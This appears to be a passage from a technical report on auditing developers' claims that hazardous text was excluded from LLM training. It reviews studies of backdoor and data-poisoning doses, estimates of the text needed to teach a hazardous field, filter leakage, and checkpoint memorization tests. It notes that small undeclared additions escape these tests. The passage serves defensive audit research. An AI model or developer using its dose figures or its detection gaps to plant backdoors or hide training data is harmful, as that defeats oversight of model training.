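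The other new evidence concerns a milder influence that needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short questions and answers that favoured one of two rival brands. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to text favouring that brand than to the same text with the names swapped. Their models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They reported doses as percentages, but their results look closer to those of Souly and colleagues when the doses are converted into tokens. About 260,000 planted tokens raised the frequency by 9.5 percentage points in the smallest model, and about 284,000 raised it by 11.1 points in a model eleven times larger, trained on eleven times as much text. The match is imperfect, because 600,000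 tokens raised it by 16.0 points in a 150-million-parameter model, while 520,000 raised it by only 11.2 points in the largest. The number of planted tokens still predicts the shift better than the percentage does, at least at these low doses.

| Study | Behaviour | Model size (parameters) | Planted tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion | 168,000 | None |
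| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion | 420,000 | Works at every size |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand | 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 points above the clean model |
| Hu and colleagues | One fixed command after a trigger | 4 billion | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | One fixed command after a trigger | 1.7 billion | 10 million | 20.8% of prompts |
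| Hu and colleagues | One fixed command after a trigger | 4 billion | 10 million | 0.8% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | One fixed command after a trigger | 4 billion | 100 million | 10.5% of prompts (average of three runs) |

The figures for the fixed command are too noisy to show whether a constant number of documents is enough for it. With 50,000 documents (10 million tokens), the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, with one run each. Even with ten times that dose, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed ended at rates between 3.8% and 20.0%. The runs do show that this behaviour took far more text to install than gibberish did. The behaviour is also simple by the standards of an exclusion claim, because the agent only had to reproduce one memorized line.

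The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size. At a planted share of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues found that larger models finished their later training with a stronger backdoor than smaller ones. In Graf and colleagues' experiments at the same share, about 40% of the brand preference survived fine-tuning in the 65-million-parameter model, compared with less than 15% in the two largest. Either trend might continue in commercial models, which are much larger than any in these experiments.

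### From triggers to knowledge

The trigger in the gibberish experiments was a string that rarely occurs in ordinary text. Nothing else in the training data taught the model what should follow it, so the billions of ordinary tokens between the planted documents could weaken the association only indirectly. A hazardous fact often has to compete with other training data. For example, if the excluded material gives the correct dosage of a real drug while thousands of ordinary web pages give an outdated one, the model has to learn the new figure while repeatedly seeing the old one.

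The brand experiment is the nearest available test of this, since the web is full of text about both brands. In the largest model, raising the planted text a hundredfold, from 520,000 to 52 million tokens, increased the shift only from 11.2 to 19.0 points. No model at any dose preferred the favoured brand more than 74% of the time, compared with about 53% for a clean model. Competing text seems to limit the effect as well as raise the dose needed. A hazardous fact about something that ordinary text never mentions, such as an obscure compound, has no competing text, so it is closer to the case of a rare trigger.

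The backdoors also required almost no new content. To produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a model only has to learn that any token may come next. The models that switched to German could already write German. The Llama model could already largely give the harmful answers that its backdoor released, because its makers had trained it to refuse such requests without removing the underlying knowledge. In each case the planted text taught the model when to do something it could already do, whereas an exclusion claim is about whether the model has the content at all.

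The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a safe lower or upper bound on the number needed to teach a model knowledge. If they all stated the same dosage and were spread over training, 250 documents would probably be more than enough for a large model, since 16 copies were enough for cued recall in *Hubble*. But the same 420,000 tokens covering pharmacology as a whole would be about 310,000 words, the length of a large textbook, in which most facts appear only once or twice.

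Nor does it follow that the dose for knowledge would stay constant as training runs grow, given that recall in *Hubble* depended on a text's share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found another quantity that follows the share. They corrupted part of the pretraining text of OLMo-style models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

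Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants that depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Their doses were much larger than those in backdoor research, and they did not test triggers, so this does not conflict with the constant count. Damage to a model's general ability to predict text depends on how much of the whole is bad, while a single isolated association can depend on how often the model has met it. Learning a field of knowledge might follow either pattern or something in between.

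By the same formula, an auditor should not expect undeclared documents to cause a noticeable drop in general performance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 1 and that corrupting 1% of the text raises perplexity by 5%. The 250 documents in the largest run, which made up 0.00016% of its training text, would then raise perplexity by 0.0008%, far too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between training runs.

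An audit meant to rule out hidden triggers therefore has to find about 420,000 tokens of undeclared text scattered over a whole run, and possibly less, since nobody tested doses between 100 and 250 documents. To support a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, the auditor needs a measurement of how many documents it takes to teach knowledge rather than a trigger.

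## How much text builds a hazardous field of knowledge

A field of knowledge such as pharmacology consists of many facts, and a model needs repeated exposure to each of them. It also has to connect them. To judge whether a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin can safely start a particular antibiotic, a model has to know which enzyme breaks down warfarin, that the antibiotic blocks this enzyme, and how far to lower the warfarin dose. If it recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will correctly answer 73% of questions that depend on three facts, but only 35% of those that depend on ten. To reach 90% on ten-fact questions, it would have to recall each fact correctly 99% of the time. An amount of text that teaches individual facts fairly well may therefore be too little to make a model competent in the field.

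### Arithmetic for a whole field

A rough estimate needs three inputs: the number of facts the model lacks (F), the number of exposures each fact requires (E), and the number of those facts in an average document (k).

documents = F × E / k

If a field consists of 1,000 facts, each fact requires 100 exposures, and each document states ten facts, a model needs 10,000 documents to learn the field, or 16.8 million tokens at the standard length. These inputs are invented, and other values would change the answer a great deal. The figure of 100 exposures lies between the 16 and the several hundred that experiments on single facts suggest.

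| Assumption | Facts | Exposures per fact | Facts per document | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 16.8 million |
| Cued recall is enough | 1,000 | 16 | 10 | 1,600 | 2.7 million |
| Small model or harder questions | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 30,000 | 50.4 million |
| Dense documents | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.4 million |
| Larger field | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 168 million |
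| Cued recall and dense documents | 1,000 | 16 | 50 | 320 | 0.5 million |

The smallest dose in the table is not far above the 250 documents that installed a backdoor. However, it assumes that the documents state a new fact every 34 tokens and that the user already knows enough to supply the cues.

The formula also treats the facts as unrelated, which could make the estimate too high or too low. A model that understands how enzymes process drugs probably needs fewer exposures to learn which enzyme handles a new one. But experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that learning the links between facts may take more text than learning the facts themselves.

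F counts only the facts that the rest of the training data does not teach. If permitted textbooks already cover 700 of the 1,000 facts well enough, the dose in the starting case falls from 10,000 documents to 3,000. The dose therefore depends on how much related material the developer's filter removed.

### A biology filter and its effect on tests

O'Brien and colleagues used dual-use biology as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens each. The filters used a list of 6,178 terms, rare in general text, that another language model had extracted from 15,231 research papers. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 34.5 million documents, or 8.42% of the total. A two-stage filter instead sent those documents to a small classifier, trained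 on about 198,000 labelled documents, and kept the ones classified as harmless. Building and running the two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Many questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers removed those, leaving 868. They also made a version that never showed the model the options together, and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

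| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Two-stage filter throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Filtering reduced accuracy to chance when the model scored the answer options separately, but removed only about 42% of the above-chance accuracy in the multiple-choice version. Chen and colleagues, who filtered text on all CBRN weapons, report a similar partial effect, a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline.

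The remaining ten points could come from hazardous documents that the filter missed, from ordinary biology, or from skill at guessing. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, because training both on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents raised each score by only about two points. Scores can also rise without correct knowledge. Filtered models often scored higher after the researchers trained them on papers deliberately rewritten to contain false biology. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

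Even the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge. It scored 18 points above chance in multiple choice, and the researchers had stopped increasing its training once it passed 50% on the full test. The experiment therefore shows how much a filter takes away from such a model, but not how many documents would have made it competent.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, except against one kind of attack that did not involve fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid a competing safeguard that suppresses knowledge after training. The filtered models appear to lack the knowledge, but they could still use it when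 the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A true claim that hazardous text was excluded from training therefore does not show that a model with a search tool is harmless.

### Short passages inside permitted documents

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can miss knowledge that occurs in passing. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on English documents, but the model picked up basic French from the little French that some of them quoted. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tested the idea using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field, training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, a classifier removed medical documents. For others, it labelled individual tokens, and the training software replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

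They compared the filters by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. To match a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing if the filter removed documents and over 7,000 times less if it removed tokens. These models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, so computing grows with the square of the number of parameters. The equivalent unfiltered models would therefore have about 330 million and 21 million parameters. The second is smaller than any model they compared, so the 7,000 figure probably comes from extending the trend beyond the data.

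The large gap in text loss between token filtering and document filtering suggests that the models still learned a good deal of medicine from documents the classifier let through, though the filters may also have differed in how much text they removed. The gap was much smaller on two sets of medical exam questions, where both kinds of filtering brought the largest models close to chance. But when the models answered consumer health questions in their own words, token filtering reduced correctness far more than document filtering did. Token filtering's extra effect on text loss may come partly from the model not having been trained to produce medical words, which matters less when it only has to pick an answer.

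In the arithmetic above, a document on another subject can also contribute exposures. A history of the First World War that explains how surgeons treated infected wounds adds to a model's medical knowledge, but a count of medical documents would not include it. An auditor who searches the declared data for hazardous material should therefore look for passages as well as whole documents.

### Two recovery figures that differ by a factor of 3,000

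Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text, but their filtered models recovered after far less fine-tuning than the biology models withstood. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after using a classifier to remove the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, until its loss on unseen PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model. At 1.03 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens, or about 60 standard documents.

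They also tried active suppression, adding one extra step every 50 training steps to make the most medical of the removed documents less probable. This did little damage to the model's predictions on other text, and recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, or about 1,240 documents.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
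| Filter | Documents with two or more listed biology terms | Most medical documents, up to 20% of tokens |
| Measure | Accuracy on test questions | Average loss on unseen papers |
| Fine-tuning stopped | After a fixed number of steps | When loss matched the unfiltered model's |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million, with resistance throughout | 0.10 million with filtering, 2.09 million with suppression added |

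The difference probably comes mainly from the measure. Medical papers share vocabulary, phrasing and structure, so a model can lower its average loss on new papers without learning many particular facts, but it needs the relevant fact to answer a question about a specific virus. The filtered model may also have had an advantage in style, because it had just trained on journal papers, while the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages. After about 16 million tokens of fine-tuning, the suppressed model with 1.03 billion parameters had long since matched the unfiltered model's loss on papers, but it still did worse on medical questions than the model that had only been filtered.

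Model size seems to explain less. With filtering alone, recovery took 0.13 million tokens in the smallest of Glarou and Jaggi's models and 0.10 million in the largest, although the largest had trained on nine times as much text. If size made recovery harder, the largest model should have needed more tokens. But none of their models came near 6.9 billion parameters, so the trend could differ at that size.

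The field and the filter probably matter too. Medicine often comes up in ordinary writing, so a model can learn the basics from passages that a document filter leaves in. The biology filter targeted specialised vocabulary, including general laboratory terms such as "Taq DNA polymerase" (an enzyme for copying DNA). A model trained without that text has to learn some of the underlying science as well as the hazardous part.

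Neither figure measures how much text a model needs in pretraining. Fine-tuning gives the model the target text in one uninterrupted stretch, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that made recovery fastest. If the same tokens were scattered over a long run, the model would have time to forget them between exposures. The fine-tuning results matter to an auditor mainly for undeclared text near the end of training. They suggest that 0.10 million tokens can restore a model's fluency in a field while it still answers questions poorly.

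Suppression also complicates the wording of an exclusion claim. A developer that uses it trains the model on the hazardous documents to make it worse at predicting them, so the developer could not truthfully say that the model had never processed them. Because an auditor would see the effects of this training in the checkpoints, the developer would also have to include the documents and the extra steps in the declared data and settings.

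### What filters leave in the declared data

If a collection starts with a million hazardous documents and the filter misses 1%, 10,000 remain in the declared data. They contain 16.8 million tokens at the standard length, the same as the dose for a whole field in the starting case above.

A miss rate of 1% is optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues found that their list of terms missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. That set consisted largely of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and real web text is more varied. The classifier in the two-stage version can also wrongly approve documents that the list has caught.

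| Hazardous documents before filtering | Left if the filter misses 1% | Left if the filter misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (0.17 million tokens) | 200 (0.34 million tokens) |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1.7 million tokens) | 2,000 (3.4 million tokens) |
| 1 million | 10,000 (16.8 million tokens) | 20,000 (33.6 million tokens) |

An auditor can judge a detection limit by comparing it with the number of hazardous documents the filter left in the declared data. If L such documents remain and a check can detect D undeclared ones, a developer that passes has probably trained on no more than L + D. If L is 10,000, improving the detection limit from 1,000 to 100 only lowers this total from 11,000 to 10,100. Lowering the limit far below L therefore adds little assurance about a broad field, and the auditor might do better to put the effort into improving the filter. If the detection limit is 100,000,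 the number of undeclared documents could be ten times L, and the filter's quality hardly matters.

This benchmark assumes that leaked and undeclared documents are equally informative, but they may not be. A filter based on specialised terms tends to miss documents that mention the subject only briefly, whereas a developer that deliberately trained on undeclared documents could have chosen the most informative ones. A careful auditor would therefore want a detection limit several times lower than the leak. The benchmark also does not apply to backdoors, because a leak of ordinary hazardous documents does not contain the trigger.

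The limit also has to account for how the documents are spread over training. If 10,000 undeclared documents all fall within one Pythia-sized segment, they make up 0.8% of its text. If they are spread evenly over 143 segments, each segment contains about 70 of them, or 0.006% of its text. An auditor would then have to detect that smaller amount in individual segments or combine weak evidence from many.

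Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from hazardous text that a filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats each missed token as having the full effect of a token in an unfiltered run, and it proposes a training method to reduce the damage. The method concentrates what a model learns about a field in a separate part of its weights, which developers can then remove. When the filter had missed 20% of the target text, or 144 million tokens, the remaining model had as much knowledge of the field as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of that text. An auditor would therefore need to know the training method as well as the filter's miss rate to judge how serious a leak is.

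By contrast, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) suggests that even an ordinary model may retain nothing from a small leak. It found that the effect of test questions planted in the training data could disappear completely in large runs on a continuous stream of new text. Those experiments used individual questions, and a model may be less likely to forget a field in which thousands of documents reinforce one another.

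Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels. When the classifier made few errors, even a slight increase made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. Filtering more aggressively, which also removed some harmless text, partly made up for a poor classifier. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a model learns more from the first few thousand leaked documents than from the next few thousand, and an auditor should be cautious about treating a small undeclared addition as negligible.

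### Doses that nobody has measured

These experiments vary filters, errors and fine-tuning, but they do not establish how many hazardous documents a model must see during pretraining to become competent in a field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions how much data, and of what quality, is needed to teach dangerous capabilities, and how this changes with scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data relate to the capabilities that emerge. It adds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This makes sense, since a few hundred missed documents can be enough to teach a single behaviour but are unlikely to cover a field.

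The clearest experiment on doses of harmful material concerns images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe, such as violent ones. They then tested it mostly with prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures. The share of outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. The share of unsafe training images mattered more than their number, since the same 96,000 unsafe images had a larger effect in a collection of one million than in one of eight million.

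That result is the opposite of the constant count for backdoors, but it may not apply to hazardous knowledge. An image generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, which would explain why unsafe output persisted even when the share of unsafe images in the training data was zero. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small part of the training data teaches it, and works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity.

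For text, the largest gap in the evidence is the lack of experiments on large models. Controlled experiments on filtering a field out of the training data stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and those on token filtering stop at 1.8 billion. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if sufficiently capable models learn from the few samples the filter misses. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. The tests are also limited, since multiple-choice questions about virology do not measure whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

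A large developer or a government could afford to measure the missing dose curve. A researcher could add 0, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 medical documents to copies of a filtered training collection, train a model on each copy, and test all the models on medical questions. Each full run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all their pretraining cost $476,000.

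## What memorization tests on checkpoints measure

An auditor who has the checkpoints and the declared data can measure how well each checkpoint fits the text the model supposedly just processed. Choi and colleagues proposed this test to catch a developer who makes up checkpoints instead of training on the declared data, hoping that the auditor can't repeat the training for many segments. The test takes little compute because it runs the model without training it, so an auditor can apply it to every segment.

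### The memorization score and the memorization delta

The memorization score compares the loss on a text d at a checkpoint W with the loss on held-out texts:

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts at W) − (loss on d at W)

The held-out texts come from the same collection as the training data, but the model never trains on them. Because banal texts also have a low loss, the memorization delta compares the checkpoints before and after segment i:

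Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

In this invented example, a developer declares that one segment contained three medical abstracts. The average loss on held-out texts fell from 3.00 to 2.98 during the segment.

| Abstract | Loss before | Loss after | Score before | Score after | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, used in training | 2.90 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Difficult, used in training | 3.50 | 3.38 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
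| Formulaic, declared but not used | 2.60 | 2.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

After the segment, the unused abstract has the highest score, and the difficult one has a negative score even though the model trained on it. The deltas separate the two abstracts the model trained on from the one it did not.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, derive almost the same quantity from a method economists call difference in differences. They compare the improvement on trained sequences with the improvement on held-out sequences over the same period. The difference estimates how much training on a text changed the model's prediction of it, if both groups would otherwise have improved equally on average.

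An auditor has to check that condition. Suppose a segment consisted of medical abstracts and the held-out texts were general web pages. Training on any medical text would then improve the model more on the declared abstracts than on the web pages, even if the model had never trained on those abstracts. Choi and colleagues avoid this by shuffling the whole collection and taking the held-out texts from the end of the shuffled list.

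### When the scores peak

The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training data into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. For each segment, the average memorization score was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after that segment, and then declined gradually. The pattern was sharper in the deltas.

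The pattern depended on the order of the texts in training and did not appear when the researchers grouped the texts by a different random order. It also held in a run that went through the same data twice, in a new random order each time. Most texts in a segment had a delta above the median at the matching checkpoint, so an auditor can test a small random sample.

The experiments mostly sampled 1% of each segment. For each segment, the auditor computes the loss on the sampled texts at two checkpoints, and also on equally large samples of held-out texts and of texts from the whole run. That makes four samples. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step on the same text, so the cost is

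4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the original training cost

This covers the memorization tests but not the repeated training of any segment that looks suspicious.

### Testing the declared order

The same deltas can show whether the model processed the data in the declared order. The auditor first estimates the median delta at checkpoint i for texts from the whole training collection. The auditor then draws n texts from the segment that supposedly came just before that checkpoint, and counts how many have a delta above the median. If the declared order were unrelated to the true one, each text would have an even chance of being above the median. The count t would then behave like the number of heads in n coin tosses, which gives a one-sided binomial test:

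p-value = P(X ≥ t), where X ~ Binomial(n, ½)

If 62 of 100 sampled texts are above the median, the p-value is about 1%, so the declared order is probably related to the real one. For 95% power at a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor needs about 270 texts if 60% of the texts in a true segment are above the median, and about 6,800 if only 52% are. Pooling the counts from all checkpoints reduces the number needed from each.

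The test is most useful when the developer cannot freely choose the order of the training data. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of every item in the data. The hashes and a random number then determine the model's starting weights and the data order. Changing a single character in one document would produce an unrelated order.

This scheme makes it hard to edit the declared data after training. If a developer deleted one hazardous document from the list, the remaining documents would produce a different order, and the checkpoints would not match it. The scheme does not prevent a developer from adding undeclared data, since the developer can still compute the order from the declared data alone. It must be in place before training starts and requires at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data.

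An order test has already exposed what appears to be a wrong declaration, although nobody was auditing the model at the time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another by measuring the correlation between the probability a model assigns to its training texts and their position in the training order. The results strongly suggest (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the original version of its dataset, although the documentation says they used the deduplicated version. Many researchers use this model to study training, and its developers had published the data in order.

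The correlations were typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but the researchers could detect them by testing up to a million short sequences. Subtracting the scores of an independent model trained on nearly the same data cut the number of sequences needed by about a factor of ten. The researchers also suggest that a developer who cannot disclose everything could reveal the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. This would help confirm the order of the run but tell an auditor little about the rest of the data.

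### A bound on missing declared data

To estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped, the auditor looks for declared texts that behave like held-out ones. The auditor sets a cutoff so that 10% of the held-out texts have deltas below it. If the model trained on all the declared texts in a segment, far fewer than 10% of them should be below the cutoff. A skipped text, however, has the same chance of being below it as a held-out text. If κ is the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped, then

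share of declared texts below cutoff = (1 − κ) × (share if all were used) + κ × 10%

The first term cannot be negative, so dividing by 10% gives an upper bound on κ:

λ = (share of declared texts below cutoff) / (share of held-out texts below cutoff) ≥ κ

Suppose 0.5% of the declared texts in an honest segment are below the cutoff. Then λ is 0.05, and the auditor can say that the developer skipped at most about 5% of the segment, although the developer actually skipped none. If the developer had skipped 5%, 0.975% of the declared texts would be below the cutoff and λ would be about 0.10. If the developer had skipped half, λ would be about 0.53.

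In the GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues removed 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The bound was tight for honest segments and consistently distinguished them from segments with even 5% missing. A high λ does not prove that the developer skipped anything, because weak memorization can also produce it. The researchers therefore use the bound to choose which segments to retrain.

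The results on Pythia models depended on their size:

| Model | Parameters | Memorization at the matching checkpoint | Bound for honest segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | Visible, but faint late in training | Loose |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Clear | Tight |
| Pythia | 410 million | Clear in the middle of training | Tight |
| Pythia | 1 billion | Clear even in the last checkpoints | Tight |

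### What a bound of 5% means in documents

For the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the researchers also computed the bound for longer training intervals between checkpoints. The bound rose with the interval, reaching about 0.05 for an honest segment at 5,000 steps. They consider this good enough for developers to save checkpoints less often, but it leaves a large amount of text unaccounted for because 5,000 steps cover about 10.5 billion tokens.

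| Segment | Tokens | 5% of the tokens | Standard documents (1,680 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1,000 steps | 0.49 billion | 25 million | about 15,000 |
| Pythia, 1,000 steps | 2.1 billion | 105 million | about 62,000 |
| Pythia, 5,000 steps | 10.5 billion | 524 million | about 312,000 |
| Run of 15 trillion tokens with 143 segments | 105 billion | 5.2 billion | about 3.1 million |

The honest bound for a 1,000-step Pythia segment was lower than 0.05, so the second row overstates how much could be missing from it. The last row assumes that the bound would stay near 0.05 at a scale where nobody has measured it.

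The bound matters for an exclusion claim because it limits how much undeclared data could have replaced declared data. With 5,000 steps between checkpoints, a bound of 0.05 allows up to 524 million undeclared tokens in a single segment. That is about 1,250 times the 420,000 tokens that were enough to install a backdoor, and 31 times the 16.8 million tokens in the rough starting estimate for a field of knowledge.

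An auditor can do better than the bound by comparing segments, since a segment with missing data should have a higher λ than an honest one. Suppose λ for an honest segment is known to be exactly 0.05 and sampling is the only source of error. A 1% sample of the 5,000-step segment contains about 51,000 sequences, which gives λ a standard error of about 0.003. At a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power, the auditor could then detect missing data making up as little as about 1.1% of the segment, which is 113 million tokens or 67,000 documents.

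Larger samples would lower that figure only slowly, because the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If the auditor sampled every text, the detection limit would fall to about 0.1%, or 6,700 documents, but by the formula above the test would take more computing than the training itself. In practice, the auditor also would not know the honest value exactly, because it changes with the learning rate and the stage of training.

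### Larger models and later stages of training

The largest model in the original memorization experiments had 1 billion parameters. Lesci and colleagues studied Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 sequences from each segment and 2,000 held-out sequences. They found that larger models memorized text more strongly and that the memorization lasted longer. The smallest model showed no detectable memorization of a text beyond the first checkpoint after training on it. In larger models, the remaining memorization levelled off after about 25,000 steps.

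Long-lasting memorization can also help reveal when a developer has spliced two training runs together, because the later checkpoints come from a model that never processed the segments declared before the splice. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, and memorization of the earlier segments stopped abruptly. They also tested checkpoints made by averaging the weights of two real ones, and these lacked the usual memorization peak for their declared segments. The results of Lesci and colleagues suggest that the splice test would fail on a model as small as 70 million parameters, because even an unspliced run would show no memorization of earlier segments.

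In much larger runs, the order of the data can remain detectable for a long time. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data. They still detected the order of the first pass, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, by testing 64 million tokens. In another OLMo model, they detected the order after 2.3 trillion further tokens, though the evidence was weaker and the test needed 256 million tokens.

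The immediate effect of training on a text weakens towards the end of a run. Both the original study and Lesci and colleagues link this to the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training proceeds. A lower rate changes the weights less at each step, so each text has a smaller immediate effect, but each step also overwrites less of what the model learned just before. Lesci and colleagues found that the final model remembered the last segments best, even though their immediate effect was smaller. The developers of Pythia had earlier found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues suspect the results differ because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods.

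Extraction tests, which check whether a model reproduces text word for word, show a similar trend. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses models would reproduce during training. Models, especially larger ones, reproduced newly processed addresses more often near the beginning of training than later. They also stopped reproducing some addresses, then reproduced them again when new training text contained similar strings of tokens, so an auditor should not assume that a peak in memorization always marks when the model processed the text.

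The weaker signal at the end of training is a problem for audits because undeclared text has the most lasting effect then. An auditor could compensate by sampling more texts from the last segments or asking the developer to save checkpoints more often near the end.

To judge whether a weak signal is suspicious, the auditor needs to know what to expect from an honest segment. Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from models as small as 410 million parameters, so an auditor could estimate it by training a much smaller model. Checkpoints from the same model may be a better guide, though. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's own intermediate checkpoints predicted its final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models did.

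The tests might also be more sensitive if they used a better measurement than loss. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) breaks down changes in loss by training step and by parameter across the Pythia models. This breakdown predicted memorization better than loss alone, especially in larger models and early in training. The improvement seems to have been smaller near the end of training, where auditors most need a stronger signal.

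None of these studies tested a model with more than 12 billion parameters. The trend with size is encouraging for auditors, but commercial models are often much larger. They also undergo other kinds of training after pretraining. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the hash-based order requires knowing the training data in advance and the model generates that data as it trains.

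### Why undeclared documents do not affect the result

These tests measure memorization only on the declared and held-out texts. If a developer trains on all the declared data and also on undeclared documents, the declared texts still have high deltas, their order still matches the checkpoints, and the bound on missing data stays low.

Extra training could disturb the scores slightly, for example by making the model forget some of the declared text. But when Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to one GPT-2 segment, a memorization test with 1% sampling showed no visible difference from an honest segment. The addition was about 246 million tokens, nearly 600 times the dose for a backdoor. They conclude that data addition "cannot be detected using memorization analysis". The test's power against undeclared documents is therefore about the same as its false-positive rate, however many documents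 the developer adds.

Their full method has other checks that can reveal large additions, but they write that it "does not address small-scale data additions" and therefore cannot yet find inserted backdoors or copyright violations. Liu and Sharma, whose own system records individual training steps, likewise criticize tests based on memorization for "low detection rates for data addition", but do not report measuring those rates. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) add in *OVIG* that evidence of exposure to the declared data does not establish that a developer followed the declared training process.

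Memorization tests can still reduce the uncertainty of an exclusion audit. A developer who passes them has probably trained on most of the declared data in roughly the declared order, so the tests make it harder to substitute a different dataset or splice in another run. Any undeclared documents would then mostly have to be added to the declared data, making training longer or its batches larger.

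An auditor might be able to detect a model's exposure to a subject without having the exact text. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six sets of facts about people under invented names, one set after another. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The classifier could distinguish the first set from the last with about 90% accuracy on questions about people left out of its training. Differences in loss alone did not explain the signal, which also appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters.

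The auditor would need to know which names to ask about, so this method could help check a list of suspected compounds but could not reveal one that nobody had thought of. The classifier also needed example facts from known stages of training. The researchers tested it only after fine-tuning, in which the model trained on each set for many steps, and they leave open whether it could recover the order of pretraining data. A few hundred documents scattered over a pretraining run would probably leave a much weaker signal.

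## What weight changes and segment retraining can reveal

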